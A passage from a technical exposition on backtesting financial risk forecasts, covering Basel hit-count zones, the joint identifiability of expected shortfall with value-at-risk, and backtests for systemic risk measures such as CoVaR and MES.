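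Dimitriadis and Puke consider this a potentially serious shortcoming of current banking regulation, which relies on hit counts. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. They estimated the other models once, on data from 2000 to 2007, while historical simulation used a window that moved forward every day, so outdated parameters may explain some of the excess hits. A one-sided binomial test of the kind regulators use, applied to all 14 years, also rejects historical simulation, with a p-value of 0.024.

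### The Basel zones

Supervisors count hits. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its daily 99% VaR with its losses over the past 250 trading days. Up to four hits put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Amber starts at five because that is the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many hits or fewer. The exact chance is 95.88%. This includes the chance of exactly five hits, which already puts a bank in amber, so the false-alarm rate is higher than 5%.

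The binomial distribution with 250 days and a hit probability of 1% gives 89.22% for the green zone, 10.76% for amber and 0.025% for red. Over four separate years, an accurate model therefore sets off at least one alarm with probability 37%. The Basel Committee's own figures show how inaccurate models fare:

| Share of losses that the VaR really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
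| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is strong evidence against a model, whereas a green one proves little, as the row for 98% shows.

Each additional hit in the amber zone raises the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, from 1.70 at five hits to 1.92 at nine. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone and 2.00 in the red zone. The Committee wanted the increase to bring the model back to the 99% standard. Five hits in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of losses, and for a normal distribution the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile. Multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70. The same calculation for seven hits gives 1.83, which is also the official figure. The Committee acknowledges that heavier tails may require a larger increase.

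Nolde and Ziegel describe the Basel count as a one-sided test. Its null hypothesis is that the forecasts are at least as high as the true VaR, because a regulator does not object to a bank that holds too much capital. They suggest that a more prudent regulator would start from the opposite hypothesis, that the forecasts are no higher than the true VaR, and ask the bank to refute it. One year of data is not enough to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. Even with no hits in 250 days, the p-value is 8.1%, and the bank would need 299 days without a hit to get below 5%.

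### VaR hits and capital based on expected shortfall

As of August 2026, the Committee's text keeps this test, although capital is now based on ES. The revised market-risk standard has an effective date of 1 January 2023, and national authorities decide when to apply it. Under the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) rulebook, each trading desk may use ES models for its capital only if it keeps passing VaR backtests.

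Under the Basel Committee's rules, a desk with more than 12 hits at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, within 12 months must switch to the standardised approach, a set of formulas prescribed by the regulator. These limits are generous. A desk with accurate VaR exceeds 12 hits at the 99% level in only about two years in a million, while a desk whose 99% VaR covers the loss on only 95% of days stays within the limit in more than half of years.

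The official count also departs from the simple binomial model. Banks compare each day's VaR with both the actual profit or loss and the hypothetical one that the previous evening's positions would have produced without further trading. They count the hits separately and report the larger number. If the two results differ, the false-alarm rate is somewhat higher than the binomial figure. A day with a missing VaR or result also counts as a hit. With the supervisor's consent, a bank may disregard some hits that it can trace to risks for which it already holds separate capital.

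The desk-level counts check only two of the levels that enter ES at 97.5%, which are 97.5% and 99%. The levels above 99% make up 40% of the range and include the largest losses, but the counts don't measure how large those losses are. Suppose a desk's losses are standard normal, and a trader then changes the positions so that every loss beyond the 99% VaR exceeds it by ten times as much as before. ES rises from 2.34 to 3.56, but both VaR values and both hit counts stay the same.

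## Why expected shortfall has to be identified together with value-at-risk

The trader who increased the losses beyond the 99% VaR raised ES but left the hit counts unchanged. A supervisor has to test the ES forecast itself to detect the change. A single function of the forecast and the loss was enough to test VaR, but ES has no such function because it violates the mixture condition.

### Two losses with the same ES

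Let the level be 0.5, so that ES is the average over the worst half of the outcomes. One loss is 10 for certain, so its ES is 10. Another is a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.75 and 20 with probability 0.25. The worst half of the gamble contains all of the 20s and, to fill it up, zeros with probability 0.25:

ES = (0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 0)/0.5 = 10.

Now toss a fair coin to decide between the two. The mixture costs 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.375. Its worst half contains all of the 20s and most of the 10s:

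ES = (0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 10)/0.5 = 12.5.

Both losses have an ES of 10, but their mixture does not. As with the variance, this means that ES has no strict identification function and no strictly consistent scoring function on any class that contains all three distributions.

The mixture has a higher ES because its worst half leaves out the gamble's zeros and includes more of the 10s than the worst halves of the separate losses do. Choosing the worst outcomes from a common pool cannot lower the average, so the ES of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the separate ES values.

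The problem also arises for distributions without jumps. At level 0.975, a standard normal loss and a normal loss with mean −2.338 and standard deviation 2 both have an ES of 2.338, but their equal mixture has an ES of about 2.36. Although the difference is small, the mixture's ES would have to be exactly 2.338 if ES had a strict identification function by itself.

Fissler and colleagues credit Weber (2006) and Gneiting with the general result that ES is neither identifiable nor elicitable on sufficiently rich classes. Many other risk measures fail too. In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) draw on a theorem by Kou and Peng about *distortion risk measures*, which include ES. These measures reweight the probabilities of large and small losses and then take the mean. Among these measures, only the mean, the quantiles and two close variants of the quantiles have convex level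 sets. Wang and Ziegel showed that this holds even for distributions with at most three possible losses, such as the ones above.

ES can be identifiable by itself on a narrow class of distributions. If every loss is normal with mean zero, ES at level 0.975 is 2.338 times the standard deviation, and the function e²/2.338² − y² identifies it among positive forecasts. But this function checks only the variance, so for losses with heavier tails, a test based on it would reject correct ES forecasts and accept wrong ones.

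### Adding the VaR forecast

The remedy is to ask for both forecasts and to check them with a function that has two components:

V1(v, y) = 1{y ≤ v} − α

V2(v, e, y) = v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α) − e.

Nolde and Ziegel use this pair. V1 is the identification function for VaR, and V2 also depends on how far the loss exceeds v. Take a standard normal loss at level 0.975, with the correct forecasts v = 1.960 and e = 2.338. On a day without a hit (a loss above v), V2 is 1.960 − 2.338 = −0.378. On a day with a loss of 3, it is −0.378 + 1.04/0.025 = 41.2. Hits occur on one day in forty and exceed VaR by 0.378 on average, so the average hit adds 0.378/0.025 = 15.1. Averaged over all days, this is 0.378, which exactly offsets the −0.378.

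A positive average of V1 means that the VaR forecasts are too high. If the VaR forecasts are correct, however, a positive average of V2 means that the ES forecasts are too low.

To prove that the pair is strict, suppose that both expectations are zero under a loss distribution F.

1. The expectation of V1 is zero, so v is the true VaR, just as when VaR is forecast alone.
2. Now that v is the true VaR, the loss exceeds it with probability 1 − α. Dividing the expectation of max(Y − v, 0) by 1 − α therefore gives the mean excess over VaR on days with a hit. Adding v gives the mean loss on those days, which is ES. The expectation of V2 is thus ES − e, and it is zero only when e is the true ES.

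The order matters because the second step uses the result of the first. V2 alone cannot identify the correct pair (v, e), because for each of infinitely many wrong values of v, some e makes the expectation of V2 zero.

In the trader's case, with forecasts of 1.960 for VaR and 2.338 for ES, the expectation of V1 stays at zero because VaR has not changed. The expectation of V2 rises from zero to 1.22, the amount by which the forecast now understates ES.

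### Conditions on the distribution

Nolde and Ziegel require a finite mean and a unique quantile. ES is infinite if the upper tail has no finite mean, as happens for the generalised Pareto distribution once its shape parameter ξ reaches 1.

If F is flat at the quantile, VaR is not uniquely determined, but ES still is. In the earlier example, the loss lies between 0 and 1 with probability 97.5% and between 10 and 11 otherwise. For any VaR forecast v from 1 to 10, the mean excess over v on days with a hit is 10.5 − v, and adding v gives the true ES, 10.5.

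If F jumps over α, V1 no longer has expectation zero at the true VaR. But Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the expectation of V2 is still zero at the correct pair. In the earlier example with six equally likely losses from 1 to 6 and α = 7/12, VaR was 4 and ES was 5.2. The losses of 5 and 6 exceed VaR by 1 and 2, so the expected excess is 0.5, and

4 + 0.5/(5/12) = 5.2.

V2 thus splits the probability of the loss of 4 correctly, without a separate rule for doing so.

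### Conditional identifiability

The two-step proof also works for functionals other than ES. Fissler and Hoga call a functional T₂ *conditionally identifiable* with another functional T₁ if T₁ is identifiable and T₂ is identifiable on every set of distributions that have the same value of T₁. They prove that the pair (T₁, T₂) is then identifiable. Fissler and Ziegel had stated this result in 2016 without a proof.

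For a forecast (r₁, r₂), the first component of the joint identification function identifies T₁, and the second identifies T₂ among the distributions whose T₁ equals r₁. If the first component has expectation zero, r₁ is correct, so the true distribution is one for which the second component identifies T₂. If r₁ is wrong, the first component has a nonzero expectation, so the forecast is rejected whatever the value of the second.

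For ES, T₁ is VaR. Among all distributions with a VaR of 1.960, ES is the mean of 1.960 + max(Y − 1.960, 0)/(1 − α), and a mean is identifiable. The variance likewise becomes a mean once we know the mean of the loss.

In the counterexample, the sure loss has a VaR of 10 and the gamble has a VaR of 0, so the correct (VaR, ES) forecasts are (10, 10) and (0, 10), and the mixture need not share either of them. A conflict would require two losses with the same VaR and the same ES whose mixture has a different VaR or ES, but any mixture of two such losses has the same VaR and ES as they do.

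The same rule does not always hold for scoring functions. Fissler and Hoga show that conditional elicitability does not guarantee that joint scoring functions exist, although VaR and ES do have them.

### All other joint identification functions

V1 and V2 are not the only possible choice. One can combine them into two new components,

V1′ = a V1 + b V2

V2′ = c V1 + d V2,

where a, b, c and d may depend on the forecasts v and e but not on the loss y. If ad − bc is never zero, the new pair is strict too, because two such equations have the solution zero only when V1 and V2 both have expectation zero. In matrix terms, one multiplies the vector (V1, V2) by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix that depends on the forecast.

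Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, there are no others. Their theorem holds for vectors of any length, and the factor h(r) for single-valued functionals is the 1 × 1 case of the matrix. The class of distributions must be convex and varied enough. For ES, "varied enough" means that for every forecast pair inside the permitted range, the class contains three distributions whose expected values of (V1, V2) form a triangle around zero. These two conditions are enough to prove the relation for the expectations. To prove it for the functions themselves, at almost all forecasts and losses, they also need distributions that concentrate around any given loss, and functions that are locally bounded and almost everywhere continuous.

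Every strict identification function for VaR and ES therefore depends on the loss only through whether it exceeded the VaR forecast v and by how much, so no choice of function removes the need for that forecast.

A tester also cannot merge the components into one number, such as the sum V1 + V2. For a standard normal loss at level 0.975, the forecasts v = 1.8 and e = 2.36 are wrong, but V1 has expectation −0.011 and V2 has expectation +0.011, so their sum has expectation zero.

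Dimitriadis and colleagues also discuss a more obvious second component, based directly on the mean loss in the tail:

e − y · 1{y > v}/(1 − α).

Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = v/(1 − α) and d = −1 gives this plain version. Since ad − bc = −1, it is as strict as V2 when combined with V1. With the six equally likely losses, however, its expectation is zero at e = 4.4 instead of 5.2, because it leaves out the part of the probability at 4 that belongs to the tail. An error in the VaR forecast also affects the two versions very differently.

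### When the VaR forecast is wrong

Suppose a loss is standard normal, the level is 0.975, and a bank reports a VaR that may be wrong. The true ES is 2.34 whatever VaR the bank reports. For each version of the second component, one can calculate the ES forecast that makes the component's expectation zero. An analyst who trusted the reported VaR would take that forecast for the true ES.

| Reported VaR | Hit rate | ES implied by V2 | ES implied by the plain version |
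|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (half the true value) | 16.4% | 4.44 | 9.87 |
| 1.80 | 3.6% | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| 1.96 (correct) | 2.5% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 2.12 | 1.7% | 2.36 | 1.69 |
| 2.33 (the VaR at 99%) | 1.0% | 2.46 | 1.07 |

If the bank reports a VaR of 1.80, which is about 8% too low, V2 implies an ES of 2.371 instead of 2.338, an error of 1.4%. The plain version implies 3.16, an error of 35%. If the bank mistakenly reports its 99% VaR, the plain version implies an ES far below that VaR.

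The plain version goes wrong because it adds up whole losses. When the reported VaR is too low, extra days count as hits, and each contributes its full loss, here at least 1.8, divided by 0.025. V2 adds up only the part of each loss beyond v, and most of the extra hits exceed v only slightly. The error of the plain version also depends on where zero is set on the loss scale. If the bank adds a guaranteed gain of 1.8 to the position, the reported VaR of 1.80 becomes 0, and the two versions agree.

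A formula that goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev explains why V2 is so much less sensitive. In the form that Noarov and Roth give, ES is the smallest value that

g(v) = v + E[max(Y − v, 0)]/(1 − α)

takes over all v, and VaR is where it takes that value. To see why, raise v by a tiny amount δ. The first term grows by δ. The excess shrinks by δ on every day with a hit, which has probability 1 − F(v). The slope of g is therefore

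1 − (1 − F(v))/(1 − α) = (F(v) − α)/(1 − α).

The slope of g is negative below VaR, zero at VaR and positive above it, so g has its minimum at VaR. The minimum value is ES, as in the second step of the proof. The slope equals the expectation of V1 divided by 1 − α, so the hit rate shows which side of the minimum the forecast is on.

The expectation of V2 is g(v) − e. Near its minimum at v = VaR, g is almost flat. A small error in v raises g by only about f · (v − VaR)²/(2(1 − α)), where f is the density of the loss at VaR, so halving the error divides its effect by about four. For an error of 0.16 the formula gives 0.030, while the exact increase is 0.033 if v is below VaR and 0.027 if it is above. The approximation works only for small errors, and a VaR forecast of half the true value nearly doubles the implied ES.

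Any error in v, upwards or downwards, makes g(v) larger than ES. A correct ES forecast therefore always looks too low when the VaR forecast is wrong. Nolde and Ziegel give bounds for the effect:

ES − e ≤ E[V2] ≤ ES − e + (F(v) − α)(v − VaR)/(1 − α).

For a reported VaR of 1.80 and a correct e, the upper bound is 0.070 and the exact value is 0.033.

The lower bound is useful to a regulator mainly concerned about ES forecasts that are too low. If the expectation of V2 is zero or negative, e is at least as high as the true ES, however wrong v is. Nolde and Ziegel describe the two conditions as equivalent, but the converse holds only if the VaR is correct. With v = 1.80 and the correct ES of 2.338, the expectation of V2 is positive. An ES forecast that is somewhat too high can also go unnoticed. The pair (1.80, 2.371) gives V2 an expectation of exactly zero, so only V1 reveals the mistake. Some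 backtests are designed around this effect of VaR errors.

V2 is also much less noisy than the plain version. With correct forecasts and 250 independent normal losses, the average of V2 has a standard deviation of about 0.20, compared with 0.93 for the plain version. In the plain version, every hit contributes at least 1.96/0.025 = 78, so one extra or missing hit in a year shifts the average by at least 0.3. The effect of 0.033 from a VaR of 1.80 is therefore far too small to detect in one year of data.

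The flat minimum also helps with estimation. A common approach is to estimate the quantile first and then use it to estimate ES. According to *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025), the expected value of the function used in the second step has zero derivative with respect to the quantile at the true quantile. This property, known as orthogonality, makes two-step estimates of ES less sensitive to small errors in the first step.

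The formula also explains the counterexample. For a fixed v, the value of g for a mixture is the average of its values for the two losses. At v = 10, g is 10 for the sure loss and 15 for the gamble, which averages 12.5. At v = 0, it is 20 and 10, which averages 15. The sure loss reaches its minimum at v = 10 and the gamble at v = 0, so no single v minimizes g for both. The mixture's g is smallest at v = 10, so its ES is 12.5. If two losses have the same VaR, the same v minimizes g for both, and the mixture's ES is the average of their ES values.

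Noarov and Roth call a functional and its smallest expected score a *Bayes pair*. The mean and variance are another such pair, because the variance is the smallest expected squared error. Computing the variance around a wrong mean therefore also always overstates it.

### Correct ES forecasts that fail calibration

To check ES forecasts for auto-calibration, a tester would collect all days with the same ES forecast and compare that forecast with the ES of the losses that followed. Noarov and Roth show that a perfect forecaster can fail this check.

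Suppose, for example, that the sure loss and the gamble from before each occur on half of all days, and a forecaster always knows which is coming. Her correct ES forecast at level 0.5 is 10 every day. But the losses over all days follow the mixture, whose ES is 12.5, so she seems to understate the risk by 2.5. A colleague who cannot tell the days apart and always forecasts 12.5 passes the check. If the first forecaster instead announces 10.01 before each gamble, the two kinds of day no longer share a forecast, and her largest discrepancy drops from 2.5 to 0.01. The check is therefore of little use, because its result depends so heavily on whether two forecasts happen to coincide.

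Noarov and Roth call a functional *sensible for calibration* if the true forecast always passes such a check. They prove that a functional without convex level sets is not sensible for calibration, using the same construction of two situations that share a value of the functional and a mixture of them that has a different value. Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that the variance is not sensible for calibration. Under the conditions of Steinwart and colleagues' theorem, a functional is sensible for calibration exactly when it is identifiable.

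Grouping days by both forecasts solves the problem. The perfect forecaster announces a (VaR, ES) pair of (10, 10) before a sure loss and (0, 10) before a gamble, so the two kinds of day fall into separate groups, and each group has the ES she announced. If the loss distributions on two days have the same VaR and the same ES, so does their mixture.

### An algorithm for joint calibration

Noarov and Roth construct forecasts that pass the joint check. They aim for *multicalibration*, which means calibration both overall and within every group on a given list, where groups may overlap. For a bank, the groups could be turbulent days, Mondays and days after a hit.

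The algorithm starts from arbitrary VaR and ES forecasts. It assumes that all losses lie between 0 and 1 and restricts the forecasts to a grid of m evenly spaced values.

1. **Check VaR.** Sort the cases into cells, where all cases in a cell belong to the same group and have the same VaR forecast and the same ES forecast. In each cell, calculate the mean of V1, square it and multiply it by the probability of the cell. If the result is below a fixed tolerance in every cell, stop.
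2. **Correct VaR.** Pick a cell that exceeds the tolerance and replace its VaR forecast with the grid value that brings the mean of V1 closest to zero. Repeat until no cell exceeds the tolerance. The ES forecasts stay as they are.
3. **Correct ES.** Take all cases with a particular VaR forecast v. Among them, look for a group and an ES forecast for which the mean of V2 is too far from zero, and replace that ES forecast with the best grid value. Repeat until none is left, then do the same for every other v on the grid.
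4. **Return to step 1.** The new ES forecasts have changed the cells, so the VaR forecasts may no longer be calibrated within them.

This procedure ends after a limited number of rounds, even though each correction of ES can undo the calibration of VaR. The proof tracks the expected check loss of the VaR forecasts. Every correction of VaR lowers this loss by at least a minimum amount, and corrections of ES leave it unchanged because it does not depend on the ES forecast. Since the loss cannot fall forever, the number of VaR corrections is limited, and so is the number of rounds. The total number of corrections is at most proportional to m⁴, while the bound on the squared calibration error is proportional to 1/m. Making the grid twice as fine therefore halves the bound but may require sixteen times as many corrections.

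The two normal losses from above illustrate this. One has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean −2.338 and standard deviation 2. Each occurs on half of all days, the level is 0.975, and the grid is fine enough to ignore. If the list contains only the group of all days and the algorithm starts from the same forecasts for every day, it first moves VaR to 1.85, the quantile of the mixture, and then ES to 2.36. If the two kinds of day are also on the list, it moves VaR to 1.96 for the first kind and 1.58 for the second, and ES to 2.338 for both. A check that groups days by ES forecast alone would merge the two kinds again and give an ES of 2.36, whereas the joint check keeps them apart because their VaR forecasts differ.

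Step 3 uses the reported VaR, which is only approximately right after step 2. Noarov and Roth allow for this in their guarantee by assuming that an error in v changes V2 by at most α/(1 − α) times that error, or 39 times at level 0.975. Near the true VaR, the change is quadratic in the error, so the guarantee is probably pessimistic there.

A more serious restriction for finance is that the density of the losses must stay between two positive limits from 0 to 1. This rules out unbounded losses, and also bounded losses whose density falls to zero towards the maximum. The theorem therefore does not cover the typical loss distribution of a trading desk. The algorithm as stated also requires the true distribution of the losses, which a user has to replace with a sample.

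### Other measures of the tail

ES is the mean of the *tail distribution*, the distribution of the worst 1 − α of the outcomes. Other risk measures apply a different functional to the same tail. Fissler and colleagues call this functional the *generator* and show that if it is identifiable, the resulting tail risk measure is identifiable together with VaR. Let V*(r, y) be a strict identification function for the generator, where r is now the forecast of the tail risk measure. The second component is then

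1{y > v} V*(r, y) + (1{y ≤ v} − α) V*(r, v).

For ES, the generator is the mean and V*(r, y) is r − y. Substituting this into the formula gives V2 multiplied by −(1 − α), so the earlier result is a special case.

The first term alone would also be strict in combination with V1. Fissler and colleagues include the second because it matches the form of the joint scoring functions. It also has the advantage that, if V* is smooth in y, the slope of the expectation with respect to v is (F(v) − α) times the slope of V*(r, v), and so is zero at the true VaR. Low sensitivity to small VaR errors is therefore not unique to ES.

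One new case is the *tail expectile*, which is the expectile of the losses beyond VaR. The expectile at level τ is the point x at which τ times the expected excess above x equals (1 − τ) times the expected amount by which the loss falls below x. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and higher levels give more weight to large losses. For an exponential loss with mean 1, VaR at 97.5% is 3.69, ES is 4.69, and the tail expectile with τ = 0.8 is 5.29.

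Conversely, if VaR and a tail risk measure are jointly identifiable, with V1 as the first component, the generator must also be identifiable, at least on distributions that are bounded below. This rules out VaR paired with the variance of the losses in the tail, because the variance is not identifiable. If the forecaster also reports ES, the rule about conditional identifiability makes the three numbers jointly identifiable. This is because, once VaR and ES are known, the tail variance is the mean of (Y − ES)² · 1{Y > VaR}/(1 − α).

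## Testing a quantile of one loss given an extreme loss elsewhere

VaR and ES describe the losses of one bank or portfolio in isolation, whereas CoVaR also takes account of another loss. Let X be the loss on a reference position, such as a market index, and Y the loss of interest, such as a bank's. CoVaR is the α-quantile of Y given that X is at or beyond its own β-quantile. For continuous losses, this means

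P(Y > CoVaR | X ≥ VaR_β(X)) = 1 − α.

The letter v now denotes the VaR forecast for X, and c the CoVaR forecast. A *distress day* is a day when X exceeds v, and a *joint hit* is a distress day when Y also exceeds c.

Fissler and Hoga use an example in which X and Y are jointly normal with mean zero, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 0.5. With both levels at 0.95, the VaR of X is 1.64 and the VaR of Y is 2.33. The CoVaR of Y is higher, at 3.23, because Y tends to be high when X is. If X and Y were independent, the CoVaR of Y would equal its VaR.

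Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, distinguish two uses of CoVaR. If X is the market and Y a bank, CoVaR measures the bank's exposure to a market crisis. If X is the bank and Y the market, it measures how much the bank's distress endangers the market. The same tests apply to both uses.

### Why the condition became "at or beyond VaR"

The original definition by Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) conditions on X *equalling* its VaR. A continuous loss has probability zero of doing so, so past data contain no days on which to check the forecast. The condition also excludes every market loss worse than VaR. Fissler and Hoga therefore follow Girardi and Ergün (2013) and condition on X being at or beyond its VaR. They also allow different levels for X and Y, since the two losses play different roles.

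The original version can also fall, implying less risk, when the link between two losses gets stronger. For two independent standard normal losses, with both levels set to 0.95, both versions of CoVaR are 1.64. At a correlation of 0.8, the original version is 2.30 and the newer one is 2.77. At perfect correlation, the original version drops back to 1.64, because Y must then equal X, while the newer one rises to 2.81.

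Papers do not always credit the newer version to the same people. Zhong and Hou (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference for Extreme CoVaR and CoES*, trace the change as described above, but Pu, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *On Joint Marginal Expected Shortfall and Associated Contribution Risk Measures*, attribute the newer version to Adrian and Brunnermeier.

### CoVaR needs the VaR of the other loss

Although CoVaR is a quantile, it has no strict identification function of its own. Fissler and Hoga prove this for every class that contains all bivariate normal distributions and their mixtures. Their example starts from the two standard normal losses with correlation 0.8, for which CoVaR is 2.77. Adding 1 to X or subtracting 1 from it shifts its VaR by the same amount, so the same days count as distress and CoVaR stays at 2.77.

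In an equal mixture of the two shifted distributions, the VaR of X is 2.28. Nearly all distress days come from the half with 1 added, where the original X has to exceed 1.28 instead of 1.64, so distress is milder on average. CoVaR falls to about 2.58 from the 2.77 that both parts share, which violates the mixture condition.

Fissler and Hoga report 3.20 for the mixture, but the correct value is 2.58. Their formula weights both halves equally among the distress days, although 99.5% of those days come from one half. The error does not affect their conclusion, because 2.58 also differs from 2.77.

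The remedy is the same as for ES. The forecaster reports v as well as c, and the tester uses two components:

V1(v, x) = 1{x ≤ v} − β

V2(v, c, x, y) = 1{x > v} (1{y ≤ c} − α).

V1 is the usual identification function for the VaR of X. V2 is the one for a quantile of Y, but it is set to 0 unless X exceeds v. When both levels are 0.95, V2 is 0.05 on distress days without a joint hit and −0.95 on days with one.

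To prove strictness, suppose that both expectations are zero.

1. As in the proof for ES, the expectation of V1 is zero only if v is the true VaR, here that of X.
2. The expectation of V2 is P(X > v) × (P(Y ≤ c | X > v) − α). Since v is the true VaR, the first factor is 1 − β, which is not zero. The second factor must therefore be zero, which makes c the α-quantile of Y on days when X exceeds its VaR. That is CoVaR.

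The proof requires that the distribution function of X has neither a jump nor a flat stretch at its β-quantile, and that the same holds for the distribution function of Y given distress at its α-quantile. It does not restrict how X and Y depend on each other. Fissler and Hoga conclude that regulators should not use CoVaR on its own. Asking for v as well adds little work for forecasters, who already need it to calculate CoVaR.

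An error in v matters more here than for ES. In the example with a CoVaR of 3.23, if the forecaster reports 1.28 for v, which is the 90% VaR of X, the expectation of V2 is zero at a CoVaR forecast of about 3.08. For small errors in v, the shift in this zero is roughly proportional to the error, whereas for ES it was quadratic. When X is exactly at its VaR, Y exceeds 3.23 with a probability of 3.4%, compared with 5% over all distress days, so adding or removing such days changes the rate of joint hits.

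Dimitriadis and Hoga show that, when the forecasts are correct, distress days occur independently with probability 1 − β, and joint hits occur independently with probability (1 − α)(1 − β). A tester can therefore compute exact p-values for CoVaR forecasts, as for VaR, or monitor the forecasts day by day, as Dimitriadis and Hoga do.

### Means instead of quantiles

CoVaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. The *conditional expected shortfall* (CoES) does, because it is the ES of Y given that X is at or beyond its VaR. Fissler and Hoga show that it is identifiable together with v and c. If e is the CoES forecast, the third component is, apart from its sign, the familiar ES component restricted to distress days:

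1{x > v} (c + max(y − c, 0)/(1 − α) − e).

*Marginal expected shortfall* (MES), introduced by Acharya and colleagues (2017), is the mean of Y given that X is at or beyond its VaR. If m is the MES forecast, the identification function for the pair (v, m) has components V1 and 1{x > v}(m − y). Neither CoES nor MES is identifiable alone. In the mixture example above, MES is 1.65 for each part but about 1.41 for the mixture.

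Pu and colleagues add another measure, the mean of Y when both losses exceed their VaRs. It too is neither identifiable nor elicitable alone. By the rule about conditional identifiability, it is identifiable together with both VaRs, because they determine the event over which the mean is taken.

### Why one joint hit rate is not enough

A simpler test would just count joint hits. Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and colleagues (2021), in *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures*, base their tests on this idea. In terms of losses and levels near one, their condition for CoVaR is that

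1{x > v} 1{y > c} − (1 − α)(1 − β)

has expectation zero. Correct forecasts satisfy it, but so do many wrong ones. With both levels at 0.95, the required rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Suppose a forecaster instead reports the VaR of X at level 0.975 and the matching CoVaR of Y at level 0.90. Her joint hits occur at a rate of 0.025 × 0.10, which is also 0.0025.

In the example with variances 1 and 2, she reports about 1.96 and 2.88 instead of 1.64 and 3.23, so she understates CoVaR by 11%. The two-part function detects both errors, since V1 has expectation 0.975 − 0.95 = 0.025 and V2 has expectation 0.025 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.00125.

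More data does not help a test of the single condition detect her error. Dimitriadis and Hoga point out that her joint hits are independent and have exactly the same distribution as those of a correct forecaster. No test that uses only the sequence of joint hits can distinguish the two forecasters, even if it checks for clusters.

Fissler and Hoga measured the loss of power in a simulation with the same normal losses. The wrong forecasts use level 0.99 for X and 0.75 for Y, so the joint rate is again 0.0025. They are 2.33 for VaR and 2.23 for CoVaR. Both tests are Wald tests, which compare averages with their estimated variability, and have a nominal size of 5%. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated records in which each test rejected the forecasts:

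| Days | Forecasts | Two-part function | Joint hit rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | correct | 6.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | wrong | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| 1,000 | correct | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | wrong | 100% | 8.3% |

The test based on the joint hit rate rejects correct and wrong forecasts equally often. Its rejection rates nearly match the probability of no joint hit, which is 28.6% in 500 days and 8.2% in 1,000. In a sample without joint hits, the estimated variability is zero, so the gap between the observed and required rates looks infinitely significant. The rejections therefore seem to come almost entirely from such samples.

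Whenever a forecaster overstates v and understates c, or the reverse, the two errors at least partly offset each other, even if the product of the levels doesn't match exactly. Fissler and Hoga kept the level for X at 0.99 and raised the level for Y in steps from 0.75. With 1,000 days, the two-part test always rejected, while the power of the other test grew only slowly.

For MES, Banulescu-Radu and colleagues average the joint-hit indicator over all levels α from 0 to 1. This uses every distress day, not just those with an extreme Y. But it is still a single condition in which errors can cancel, so a rejection is more informative than a pass. In their application to large US financial institutions, the tests rejected one-day forecasts for most firms during the crisis of 2008–2009. At a one-month horizon, they no longer rejected the MES forecasts, which could mean that those forecasts were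 better or that their errors cancelled.

### Identifiable but not elicitable

VaR and ES have joint scoring functions, but the pair (v, c) has none with a smooth expected score, as Fissler and Hoga prove.

The difficulty appears if we naturally try to score forecasts by adding the check loss for v to a check loss for c that applies only on distress days. Near the true VaR, a small increase in v hardly changes the first loss, but it reduces the number of days on which the second loss applies. The forecaster can therefore lower her expected total loss by overstating v.

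The general proof uses the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function of two variables. The slope of the expected score in v, differentiated with respect to c, must equal the slope in c, differentiated with respect to v. By Osband's principle, the two slopes have the form

slope in v = h11 E[V1] + h12 E[V2]

slope in c = h21 E[V1] + h22 E[V2],

where the factors h depend only on the forecasts. It is enough to consider independent losses, with distribution functions F for X and G for Y and densities f and g. Then E[V1] = F(v) − β and E[V2] = (1 − F(v))(G(c) − α).

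1. At the true values, the two mixed derivatives are h12 (1 − β) g(c) and h21 f(v). They must be equal for every distribution with the same VaR and CoVaR. Since one can change the density f(v) without changing g(c), h21 has to be zero, and then h12 has to be zero too.
2. At other forecasts, the first mixed derivative is now the slope of h11 in c times F(v) − β. The second is G(c) − α times a bracket that contains −h22 f(v). One can again change f(v) while keeping F(v) and G(c) fixed. The first derivative stays the same, so h22 has to be zero.
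3. The slope in c is therefore zero everywhere. The expected score does not depend on the CoVaR forecast at all, so it cannot reward a correct one.

VaR and ES avoid this problem because the slope of the ES component in v is a multiple of the expectation of V1, so the mixed derivatives can match. The CoVaR component lacks this property. Fissler and Hoga prove the same negative result for MES with VaR, and for CoVaR and CoES with VaR.

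### Comparing VaR first and CoVaR second

Fissler and Hoga's solution is to keep the two penalties separate:

S1 = (1{x ≤ v} − β)(v − x)

S2 = 1{x > v} (1{y ≤ c} − α)(c − y).

*Lexicographic order* ranks forecasters by average S1, lowest first, and uses average S2 only to break ties, so average scores of (1, 4) beat (4, 1). A forecaster can no longer gain by overstating v to avoid the second penalty, because doing so raises the expected S1. Among forecasters with the correct v, the one with the correct c has the lowest expected S2, so the true pair is the unique best forecast.

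With real data, however, two different VaR models almost never have equal average scores. Applying the order strictly would then mean choosing the model with the slightly better VaR forecasts and ignoring CoVaR, the quantity of interest. Fissler and Hoga therefore test the null hypothesis that the VaR forecasts are equally good and that the new model's CoVaR forecasts are no better than the benchmark's.

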